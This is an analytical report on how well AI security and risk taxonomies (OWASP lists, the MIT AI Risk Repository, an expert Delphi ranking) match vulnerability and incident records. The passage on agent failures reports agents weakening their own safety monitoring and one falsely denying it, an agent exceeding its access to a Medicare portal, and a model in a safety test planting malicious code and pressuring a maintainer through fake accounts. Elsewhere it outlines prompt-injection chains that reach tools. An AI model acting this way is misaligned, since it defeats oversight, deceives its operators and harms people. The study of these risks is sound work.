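| Tests on a random sample of live applications | Most attacks fail or do little harm | Some attacks succeed and do harm | Many attacks could succeed |
| Logs of real attempts | Many attempts, little harm | Harmful attacks filed under other categories | Few attempts |
| Similar applications with and without defences | Many more incidents without them | Gap appears only after relabelling | Few incidents in either group |
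| Rereading existing records for any use of injection | Few extra cases | Many extra cases | Few extra cases |

Comparing similar applications with and without defences would test the defence effect most directly. If unprotected applications had as few injection incidents as protected ones, despite comparable use and equally valuable data, that would be strong evidence against OWASP's explanation. Companies that invest in defences may attract more attackers, so researchers would need to compare applications facing similar threats, or follow the same applications before and after a defence was added.

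Rereading the records would take much less work. Researchers could pick 300 at random from the 6,142 with published text and mark every one in which prompt injection played any part, even if another category described the result better. They could then estimate the share of records involving injection to within about six percentage points.

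## AI software flaws and agent failures compared with the lists

Most of the records behind the 2026 LLM list were disclosed software flaws, and a classifier gave each record one category. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) sorted a smaller set of flaws by hand and allowed each one several categories. They used GitHub's security advisories, which are public notices of flaws in open-source software.

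### A hundred advisories sorted by hand

The researchers searched advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "langchain" and "openai", and found 295. GitHub's records have no field showing whether a flaw involves an LLM, so the researchers also checked the 133 affected software packages one by one. They judged that 33 packages, with 35 advisories, had little to do with LLMs.

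They then drew 100 advisories at random from the remaining 260. Two people independently labelled each one using the 2025 LLM list. Their kappa was 0.76 before they discussed their disagreements, which is good for categories that Harang had criticised as overlapping. Being able to assign two labels when both applied probably helped.

| Entry | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Advisories with this label |
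|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | 17 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | 44 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | 20 |
| System prompt leakage | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | 17 |

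The 2025 list matched these disclosures fairly well. Its first three entries account for 79 of the 136 labels, compared with an average of 41 for three entries chosen at random and 82 for the three most common entries. The rank correlation is 0.53, just short of the 0.56 needed for statistical significance with ten entries. The 2026 order has a correlation of 0.68, but some of that agreement may arise because the 2026 edition drew on GitHub's advisories.

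Much of the match depends on the supply chain label. Almost any flaw in an open-source package is a supply chain risk to the companies that build on it, so the labellers could have justified applying the label to all 100 advisories. Without the supply chain entry, the correlation for the 2025 list falls to 0.45.

The published totals also imply that at least eight advisories fit none of the ten entries. Of the 100 advisories, 63 had one label and 37 had several, including at least seven with three or more. That makes at least 144 labels, but the ten entries account for only 136. The rest must be the "miscellaneous" label, so the list covered at most 92% of the advisories.

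Misinformation ranked second in the 2026 list's incident data but got no labels here, probably because people don't issue software advisories for deepfakes. Shifat and colleagues similarly caution that the two empty categories may reflect what people report rather than an absence of risk.

### Familiar flaws reached by a new route

The flaws in the code were mostly of long-known types. Among the 295 advisories, the most common weakness was code injection, with 24, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialisation, with 22 each. OS command injection and cross-site scripting each had 19. Five of the study's ten most common weaknesses are also among MITRE's ten most exploited. None of the study's ten is a memory error, probably because most of the packages were written for Python or JavaScript, which manage memory automatically.

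Shifat and colleagues conclude that LLM software has inherited known weaknesses and hasn't introduced new ones. They would have had difficulty finding new ones with their method, because whoever files an advisory normally picks its weakness type from the existing CWE catalogue. Their conclusion also applies only to flaws in packages, not to cases such as a model following a malicious instruction in a company's private chatbot.

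One of their examples is a flaw in spacy-llm, a package that connects language models to text-processing software. The package builds prompts from templates, and an attacker who could influence a template could make the server run code. CWE classifies the flaw as code injection, which helps the package's developers see that they should stop treating untrusted text as code. The researchers also use the flaw as an example of the LLM list's supply chain entry, which is more useful to the package's users, who need to know that they depend on the package and must update it.

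Shifat and colleagues correctly argue that the CWE label doesn't show how an attack would travel through prompts and model output, but "supply chain" doesn't describe that route either. The LLM list describes another advisory better. In that case, an attacker's prompt influences what a model sends to a tool, and the system passes it unchecked to an interface that runs commands. The sequence involves prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency, and each label identifies a different place where a developer could have stopped the attack.

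Of the 18 advisories labelled prompt injection, 13 were also labelled output handling, excessive agency or both. This matters for the dispute over prompt injection's low incident count, because a classifier that had to choose one category could have put any of those 13 in another. The advisories don't show how often that happened in the 2026 list's own data.

### AI products in the exploited catalogue

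By late November 2026, KEV listed at least twelve flaws in products built for AI work. A KEV listing means a flaw has been exploited, which an advisory alone doesn't show.

Six of them were in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents from ready-made blocks, according to CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026). CISA listed one of these on 5 May 2025, according to Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), and another in July 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026). Paganini's *U.S. CISA adds Langflow, Apache Tomcat, and N-able N-central flaws* (2026) reported one more in August.

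Two of the flaws were in LiteLLM, a gateway that connects a company's software to many different models. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* covers one, and eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) covers the other.

The remaining four were in separate products:

- Ray, which spreads AI computing over many machines, joined on 17 August, according to Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* (2026).
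- MLflow, which developers use to keep track of their models, followed two days later, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026) notes.
- GPUStack, which manages the processors that run AI models, was one of three additions that Lee (2026), in *Weekly Security Brief*, reported for 9 November.
- MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images, appears under 23 November in 0dayNews' *KEV Change Log*.

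The table matches nine of the twelve to the web Top 10.

| Product and listing date | Exploited weakness | Entry in the 2025 web list |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow, May 2025 | Missing authentication or code injection | Authentication (7) or injection (5) |
| Langflow, March 2026 | Code injection | Injection (5) |
| Langflow, July 2026 | Authorisation bypass | Access control (1) |
| Langflow, August 2026 | Code injection | Injection (5) |
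| LiteLLM, 2026 | Command injection | Injection (5) |
| LiteLLM, September 2026 | Improper authentication | Authentication (7) |
| MLflow, August 2026 | Server-side request forgery | Access control (1) |
| GPUStack, November 2026 | Improper authentication | Authentication (7) |
| MONAI Label, November 2026 | Path traversal | Access control (1) |

All nine fit the web list, which OWASP didn't write for AI products. They fit the LLM list less well, because it has no entry for a server that fails to check who is logging in. Shifat and colleagues' labellers used the supply chain entry for six advisories of that kind. That label makes sense for a company that installs Langflow, but Langflow's own developers would have learned more from the web list.

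The first row shows that even a single flaw can be hard to classify. VulnCheck classified it as missing authentication and NVD as code injection. Both are reasonable, since the server ran code without checking who had sent it. The security company Expel found much the same failure in all six Langflow flaws it considers most pressing.

None of the nine is recorded as prompt injection, the LLM list's first entry. This is weak evidence that attackers seldom use it, because KEV leaves out most flaws in companies' own chatbots. Some cases may also be recorded under other labels. Expel calls prompt injection the most severe category of exploitation for Anthropic's Claude tools, but describes its three priority flaws in those tools as command execution, data exfiltration and command injection.

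AI products are still a small part of the catalogue. CISA added 324 flaws in 2026 up to 27 November, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). At least nine of them, about 3%, were in the products above. Including general-purpose software that AI systems often use, such as the workflow platform Kestra, would raise the count slightly.

KEV doesn't include every AI software flaw that attackers target either. CrowdSec saw 275 internet addresses try to exploit another Langflow flaw between 19 and 31 August, but CISA hadn't listed it by 27 August. Expel found "exploit evidence" for 4.2% of more than 1,250 AI-related CVE entries, but it counted published demonstrations and high EPSS scores as evidence, so attackers have probably exploited a smaller share.

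The attackers' aims were often ordinary as well. eSecurity Planet reports that Microsoft documented intrusions involving LiteLLM and Kestra in which attackers stole credentials and used the victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. According to the security firm WatchTowr, quoted by SecurityWeek, attackers began exploiting the MLflow flaw within hours of it getting a CVE identifier and took passwords and keys for cloud services. An AI server is a good target for credential theft because it may hold keys to many other systems.

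### The list for agents

OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. It covers agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out actions with software tools. Failures from 2026 can therefore be used to test it as a forecast.

According to *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), hundreds of people contributed to the list, reviewers left thousands of comments, and a board of experts from organisations including NIST, Microsoft and the Alan Turing Institute examined the drafts. In its press release, the OWASP GenAI Security Project gives a smaller figure for contributors, more than 100 industry leaders. Neither account mentions a scoring formula or explains what decided the order.

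The last column shows which entries describe something that could go wrong without an attacker.

| Place | Entry | What it covers | Possible without an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions that redirect an agent | No |
| 2 | Tool misuse | An agent using a legitimate tool destructively | Yes |
| 3 | Identity and privilege abuse | An agent acting beyond its intended access | Yes |
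| 4 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Poisoned tools or other components | No |
| 5 | Unexpected code execution | An agent running harmful code | Definitions differ |
| 6 | Memory and context poisoning | Bad data planted in what an agent remembers | No |
| 7 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Forged or intercepted messages between agents | No |
| 8 | Cascading failures | One fault spreading through many agents | Yes |
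| 9 | Human-agent trust exploitation | People approving harmful actions because they trust an agent | Definitions differ |
| 10 | Rogue agents | Agents pursuing goals their owners didn't set | Definitions differ |

In the launch announcement, Sotiropoulos and colleagues say the ten entries were a response to incidents and "are not theoretical risks". They name an incident for six of them, including rogue agents, but none for identity abuse, inter-agent communication, cascading failures or trust exploitation. Those four may still be good warnings, but the announcement gives less reason to believe they were already common.

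The definition of a rogue agent matters most for the forward test. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", none of which requires an attacker. Auth0, which sells login software, defines rogue agents as "compromised" ones, and Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* calls them "compromised or malicious". If an agent must be compromised to count, one that misbehaves by itself may not fit anywhere on the list.

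### Agent failures in 2026

OWASP's round-up of incidents covers 1 January to 11 April 2026, and OWASP says it isn't meant to be exhaustive. According to Claw Times, it describes eight incidents and matches each to entries on both the LLM list and the agent list. This isn't an independent test of how well the lists cover real incidents, because the same project wrote the lists, chose the incidents and matched them.

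The best-known case is a breach of Mexican government agencies. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* reports that the attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to help them study their targets and develop attacks, and that they exposed about 150 GB of data. The breach is hard to place on the agent list because the attackers used AI as a tool against someone else, while the list's entries mostly concern things that go wrong with an organisation's own agents. "Weaponised LLM abuse" would have fitted better, but OWASP considered that category for the 2026 LLM list and didn't give it an entry.

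The exploited AI products fit the agent list more easily. The LiteLLM flaw from September could let someone without valid credentials open an authenticated session and perhaps reach the tools connected to it. That flaw could be classed as identity and privilege abuse, ranked third, or supply chain, ranked fourth. Supply chain is again the safer match for Langflow's code injection flaws. They resemble unexpected code execution, but Auth0's definition of that category requires the agent itself to generate and run the command, whereas attackers could send code straight to the Langflow server.

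#### Misbehaviour without an attacker

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In one June incident, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach fits OWASP's wording for rogue agents, or for identity and privilege abuse if the agent only exceeded its intended access.

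On 20 October OpenAI described two more troubling cases (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). The agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Over-persistence could count as tool misuse, which is second on the list, while an attempt to escape oversight would belong under rogue agents, which is tenth. The ranking test therefore depends on the agents' motive, which OpenAI couldn't establish.

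In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. The test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, so it provides little evidence of how often this would happen in normal use.

The model doesn't seem to have attacked out of ignorance of the harm. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the attack rate didn't fall, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their behaviour outside a test is less certain.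 In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

This incident fits the agent list because, from the institute's perspective, the model was a rogue agent. It also fits the web Top 10, which ranks supply chain attacks third, because the model attempted such an attack on the software project. The agent list's supply chain entry fits less well because it covers the components an agent relies on, not software that an agent tries to corrupt.

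#### Was tenth place too low?

| Failure | Best match on the agent list | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican government breach | None | – |
| LiteLLM authentication flaw | Identity and privilege abuse, or supply chain | 3 or 4 |
| Langflow code injection flaws | Supply chain, or unexpected code execution | 4 or 5 |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | Rogue agents, or identity and privilege abuse | 10 or 3 |
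| OpenAI agents weakening monitoring | Rogue agents, or tool misuse | 10 or 2 |
| UK AI Security Institute test | Rogue agents | 10 |

The OWASP entry that most directly describes failures without an attacker comes last, though OWASP deserves credit for including it months before most of these cases. Two of the three failures without an attacker could arguably go under entries near the top, but a security team reading about tool misuse might not think of an agent that weakens its own monitoring.

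A ranking by harm might still put rogue agents low. The reported damage from the Medicare breach was minor and the institute's test caused none, whereas the Mexican attackers exposed a large amount of government data. The argument for ranking rogue agents higher is that an agent that deceives its operators could do far more damage with wider access. These incidents are too few to show how likely that is.

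Counting cases would be no fairer, because the totals depend on which companies publish them. If most of OpenAI's 19 cases belong under rogue agents, that entry could easily have the most recorded incidents on the list. If OpenAI had published nothing, the entry might have only the one incident from the institute's test. A company that publishes nothing about its agents looks safer than OpenAI in such a count, regardless of what its agents do. Publication can also be slow. The Australian government didn't hear about the June breach until September.

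A better comparison would need several companies to report incidents under the same rules, along with how many tasks their agents had carried out. The number of tasks matters because nineteen cases would be alarming in a thousand tasks but might not be in a hundred million.

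## AI risk taxonomies compared with the AI Incident Database

OWASP's lists concern security, and most of the records used to test them so far describe software flaws. Many AI harms involve no such flaw, as when a hiring tool rejects qualified women or a fake video promotes a bogus investment. Researchers have proposed dozens of taxonomies that also cover these harms, and news reports provide a record to compare them with.

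### How the MIT repository merges published taxonomies

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of risks taken from published taxonomies, or frameworks. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024) searched academic databases, followed citations in both directions and asked authors whose frameworks they had found to suggest others. They copied each risk as its authors had presented it, with a quotation and page number.

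To sort the risks in *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) chose the existing taxonomy that seemed to fit best and tried to place every risk in it. When a risk didn't fit, they added or changed a category, and they repeated this until the categories worked for the whole database. The first version drew on 43 frameworks, and they report that by March 2026 the repository held 1,725 risks from 74.

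The result has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The last column gives the share of the 65 frameworks then in the repository that mentioned each domain.

| Domain | Examples | Subdomains | Frameworks mentioning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Biased decisions, hateful output | 3 | 70% |
| Privacy and security | Leaked personal data, attacks on AI systems | 2 | 68% |
| Misinformation | False answers, loss of a shared reality | 2 | 46% |
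| Malicious actors and misuse | Fraud, propaganda, cyberattacks, weapons | 3 | 71% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance, loss of autonomy | 2 | 49% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Inequality, job losses, energy use | 6 | 76% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Unreliable systems, AI pursuing its own goals | 6 | 75% |

The average framework mentioned eight of the merged list's 24 subdomains, and the broadest mentioned 19. The list does not order the subdomains by importance, although 272 experts have since ranked them.

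### What the AI Incident Database counts

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the database's definition of an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. Because allegations and near misses qualify, the database's entry requirements are much looser than KEV's.

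The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. Anyone can submit a report, and a leaderboard encourages people to submit more. Volunteer editors review the submissions and group reports of the same event into one incident. In January 2025 the database contained 869 incidents based on 4,406 media reports. Slattery and colleagues say it contains more than 3,000 "real-world instances", but they probably counted reports rather than incidents.

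### Developers, researchers and incidents in the same categories

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović et al., 2025) sorted the risks developers describe, the risks researchers describe and the 869 incidents into the repository's seven domains.

Rao and colleagues took the developers' risks from model cards, the short documents that accompany models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. In July 2024 the site had 461,181 cards. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no substantive content, mostly because the developer had left the template unchanged. The remaining 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, contained 37,401 mentions of risks. The researchers' risks came from an earlier version of the repository, which had 967 risks from 43 frameworks.

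Rao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract the risks from the cards and classify each one three times, and they kept a category only if it came up at least twice. They used the same procedure for the incidents but kept the repository's manual labels for the researchers' risks.

| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | about 15% | 27% |
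| System safety, failures and limitations | 37% | about 25% | 24% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The researchers' figures for discrimination and system failures are approximate. The other five figures leave 40% for these two together, and in the 65-framework version of the repository the ratio between them is 15 to 26.

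#### How far apart the columns are

A simple way to compare two columns is to calculate the share of mentions that would have to move to another domain for the columns to match. This share is the sum of the differences in the domains where incidents have the larger share. For developers, those domains are malicious use (18 percentage points), privacy and security (5), misinformation (3), socioeconomic harms (about 3) and human-computer interaction (about 1), so about 30% of developers' mentions would have to move. Developers have the larger share in the other two domains, by 17 points for discrimination and 13 for system failures, which gives the same total.

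The figure for researchers is about 24%. Half of that is discrimination, which is much more common among incidents than in the frameworks. Most of the surplus is in socioeconomic harms.

Comparing the domains by rank gives a very different result. The developers' ranking has a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking by incidents, or 0.93 if the developers' two smallest domains are swapped. The researchers' ranking has a correlation of only 0.36, and with seven domains it would need to be about 0.71 before chance is an unlikely explanation. Malicious use ranked fourth in developers' mentions and third among incidents, even though its shares were 4% and 22%. The developers' column would therefore work well for deciding which domain to tackle first, but dividing a budget by its shares would leave far too little for malicious use, if incidents are the right guide.

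#### How accurate the sorting was

Rao and colleagues tested the classifier on risks in the repository that people had already labelled. It matched 83% of those labels, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 81% over the seven domains. They report no such test on the incidents, which are news stories rather than one-line descriptions of risks.

The classifier's errors may also have affected the comparison. It put 32 risks under malicious use and 26 under misinformation that the repository had filed elsewhere. If Rao and colleagues tested all 967 risks, those 32 amount to 3.3 percentage points. If the classifier also assigned incidents to malicious use too often, it would raise that category's share of incidents but not its share of researchers' risks, which were labelled manually. Those two shares differ by only five points. The classifier may have missed other cases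 of malicious use, which would offset some of the increase.

The study can't test coverage because the classifier had to choose one of the seven domains, with no option for "none of these".

For the developers' column, Rao and colleagues say they counted all 37,401 mentions, including duplicates, but the shares for the two largest domains are the same as in their catalogue of 2,863 distinct risks. That would be a surprising coincidence, given that 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of others, so the published shares may all come from a single count. If the shares do include duplicates, a popular model's card that thousands of people copied was counted thousands of times.

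### Do experts overlook fraud and manipulation?

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both tend to overlook malicious use and misinformation, which they call "blind spots". They single out fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which made up 15% of the incidents.

#### Developers

The developers' gap on malicious use is 18 points, too large for the classifier's known errors to explain. But a model card describes the limits of one model, so the developer of a model that reads X-rays has little reason to discuss investment scams. About 62% of the models on Hugging Face were language models, while many of the scams in the news rely on fake video or cloned voices.

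Developers also seem to mention misuse more where it is more relevant. Models that take several kinds of input, such as text and images, accounted for about 2% of the risks in the catalogue but 14% of those under malicious use. The number of such risks is small, so this is only weak evidence. A better test would count how many model cards for face or voice generators warn about impersonation.

Even when developers recognize a risk, they may describe it too vaguely to be useful. The model card for one text-to-video model listed the risk "outputs realistic faces". This describes a capability but doesn't explain that a criminal could use it to impersonate a celebrity or a victim's relative.

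#### Researchers

The case against researchers is weaker. Malicious use makes up 17% of the risks they list and 22% of incidents, and 71% of the frameworks in the later version mention it, nearly as many as mention the most common domain. Misinformation appears in 46% of frameworks, so it is much less neglected than its 6% share of mentions suggests.

A subject's share of mentions depends heavily on how finely authors divide it, so a larger share doesn't necessarily mean that they consider it more important. In the 65-framework version, risks from several AI systems interacting and risks of false or misleading information each make up 3% of the risks. About three frameworks supplied all the risks from interacting systems, roughly 16 each, while 37% of frameworks mention false or misleading information.

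The evidence is better for fraud specifically. It accounts for about 5% of the risks in that version of the repository but about three times that share of incidents. Cyberattacks and weapons make up another 5% of the risks but almost none of the incidents, so researchers' mentions of malicious use cover a different mix of crimes from the news. Researchers give fraud less space than journalists do, but they don't ignore it, since 40% of the frameworks include it.

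The repository defines fraud, scams and targeted manipulation broadly enough to include plagiarism, blackmail and the creation of humiliating or sexual images. A high count can therefore reflect schoolchildren making fake nude pictures of classmates as well as criminals emptying bank accounts, which call for different precautions.

#### Foresight and blind spots

Rao and colleagues judge the researchers' other mismatch more favorably. Socioeconomic harms make up 18% of the risks researchers mention but 4% of incidents, and they call this attention "forward-looking" because such harms develop slowly and seldom make the news. They therefore credit experts with foresight when they mention a risk more often than it appears in incidents, but see a blind spot when they mention it less often. Under that rule, the data could hardly show that experts worry too much about any risk. OWASP's explanations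 for prompt injection's low incident count have the same problem.

Some of the asymmetry is justified, though, because recorded frauds show that AI-assisted fraud happens, but a harm can also occur without being recorded. The incidents are therefore a stronger reason for developers to say more about fraud than for researchers to say less about inequality.

### What press reports leave out

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of incidents depends on how many people are exposed to a system, how often it harms them, and how likely anyone is to notice and report the harm. Two kinds of AI harm with the same number of people exposed can therefore have different counts, because one occurs more often or is more likely to be noticed and reported.

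| | Voice-cloning scams | Unfair hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmed | 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 people | 1 in 50, or 20,000 people |
| Cases that reach the press | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 2 |

In this invented example, the hiring software harms 20 times as many people but produces a fifth as many recorded incidents. The difference in reporting is plausible because victims know when their money is gone, but a rejected applicant may never learn that software made the decision.

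Other researchers describe the same bias. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that the records favour acute, alarming events that come to the attention of the law. Emotional dependence on a chatbot may build up over months without producing an event a newspaper would report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examined 1,901 incidents, adds that databases built on media coverage over-represent large companies from English-speaking countries.

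The incident records also omit many of the security failures that other catalogues track. Only about nine of the 869 incidents (1%) were attacks on AI systems or security flaws in them, while KEV alone now lists at least twelve exploited flaws in AI products. The rare catastrophes that worry some experts are missing because a harm that has never happened can't have an incident report.

#### One entry, many harms

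Sidhu and colleagues ask when a repeated failure should count as one incident and when as many. The answer can greatly change the count. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that these entries represented two conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

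The jump came from a few broad entries, including one based on OpenAI's statement about its users. A table of shares like Rao and colleagues' gives such an entry the same weight as an entry about a single rude reply.

#### What the editors look for

Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes the 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026 and warns readers not to treat their number or location as a measure of frequency. After seeing reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press, working backwards in time. That search added 14 of the 25 new incidents under political and civic influence, all concerning Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people.

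This work was useful because it preserved cases that the international press had ignored. But it also means a category's size depends partly on what the editors were interested in at the time. A similar search for wrongly refused welfare payments, for example, might add incidents to a domain that now looks almost empty.

#### Counting harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose starting with a precise question, such as how many conversations of a certain kind between US users and chatbots end badly each year. Analysts would then estimate harm and exposure separately and compare how fast each is growing. If harm grows faster than use, the systems or the ways people use them are probably becoming more dangerous. If experts can't narrow an estimate to within a factor of 100, analysts should decline to give one.

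This would need much better data on use, and new laws may not supply the data on harm either. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents but doesn't require authorities to pool or publish them. California's law covers only a handful of the most advanced developers and doesn't require public disclosure.

### How the mix has changed since

Most of the 869 incidents happened before Rao and colleagues collected the model cards, so the comparison mainly tests whether experts described what had already happened. Later incidents allow a rough test of prediction. The group behind the repository also runs a tracker that uses a language model to sort incidents in the AI Incident Database into the same domains.

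MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes 35% of all incidents, and 57% of those from 2025, to malicious actors. Of the 426 incidents attributed to malicious actors, 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. These figures imply a total of about 1,200 incidents, so they predate the tracker's current total of 1,600. MIT AI Risk Initiative also reports that fraud's share of incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell. About half of all incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images.

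To match the 2025 mix of incidents, at least 53% of the developers' mentions and 40% of the researchers' would have to move to another category, because the gaps in malicious use alone are that large. Developers had begun to adjust. The share of their risks that concerned malicious use rose fourfold between 2022 and 2024, but only to 4%. The 2025 comparison is the strongest evidence for Rao and colleagues' conclusion, because these incidents came after the warnings.

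The trend may have causes other than an increase in fraud. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing biases in the database: public interest in AI brings in more reports, but each incident gets less coverage as AI becomes routine. Coverage may not decline equally across domains. If editors and journalists have tired of chatbots' mistakes but not of deepfakes, fraud's share of incidents would rise even if the amount of fraud stayed the same. Some deepfakes, such as a fake video of a prime minister, could also get more coverage because they are easy to find and show.

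Part of the change since Rao and colleagues' study may also come from how incidents were classified. Their 4% for socioeconomic and environmental harms is about 35 incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative counts no more than three in any year from 2015 to 2025, or at most 33 in all. The two classifiers probably draw the category's boundary differently, and may do the same for fraud.

In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two people classified ten incidents independently and then agreed on final labels. The researchers compared these labels with those from eight language models. When sorting incidents into the seven domains, most models agreed with the final labels about as well as the two people had agreed with each other. With ten incidents, however, one changed label moves the score by ten percentage points. The researchers also refined one of their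 prompts on the same ten incidents they used to test it. They plan a larger study with new incidents.

The two trained reviewers agreed much less about how serious each harm was, even though they read the same reports with the same instructions. Their weighted kappa was 0.31, which the researchers call only "fair". Ranking by severity would correct for the weight that simple counts give to minor incidents, but it would rely on judgements about which the reviewers often disagreed.

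## An expert ranking of 24 AI risks, and the limits of testing it

In late 2025 some of the MIT repository's creators asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge how much harm each of its 24 kinds of risk could cause by 2030. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) published the answers in June as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Many of the harms in the survey have never happened, so the resulting ranking is much harder to test than a list of software flaws.

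### How the panel rated the risks

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm.

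For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including these two:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Worse injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
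| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

The researchers raised the top threshold after a pilot test because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. This left the gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. The other kinds of harm include damage to privacy, the environment and democracy. For democracy, the top level is "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". The scale does not cover harm to AI systems themselves, so the researchers warn against drawing conclusions from the low rating for AI welfare, one of the 24 risks.

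Experts rated each risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

### Five risks within 0.05 of one another

These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. The last column gives the chance of catastrophic harm with mitigations.

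| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics, or racing to release AI systems | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
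| False information, spread inadvertently | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The five risks are effectively tied, since their means differ by at most 0.05. Raters could close that gap by moving five percentage points from one level to the next, or 1.25 points from negligible to catastrophic, and few people can judge a five-year risk that finely. Different experts also rated different risks (120 claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities and 68 in competitive dynamics), so the whole difference could come from one group being slightly more pessimistic.

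It is also doubtful that these five belong above all the others. The published figures imply that under business as usual, AI misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals in conflict with people's, had about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, and governance failure about 14%. Both figures are higher than the one for false information, which ranked in the top five by mean severity.

Summaries of the study list different top priorities, as expected with scores this close. A press release from the University of Queensland (2026), where several of the researchers work, names cyberattacks, weapons development, competitive pressures and governance failure. A heading in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's own results page, names three risks. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that five risks "stood out with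 higher probabilities", but misalignment and competitive dynamics were almost level, at about 17%, so there was no clear gap after the fifth.

#### Severity is not expected damage

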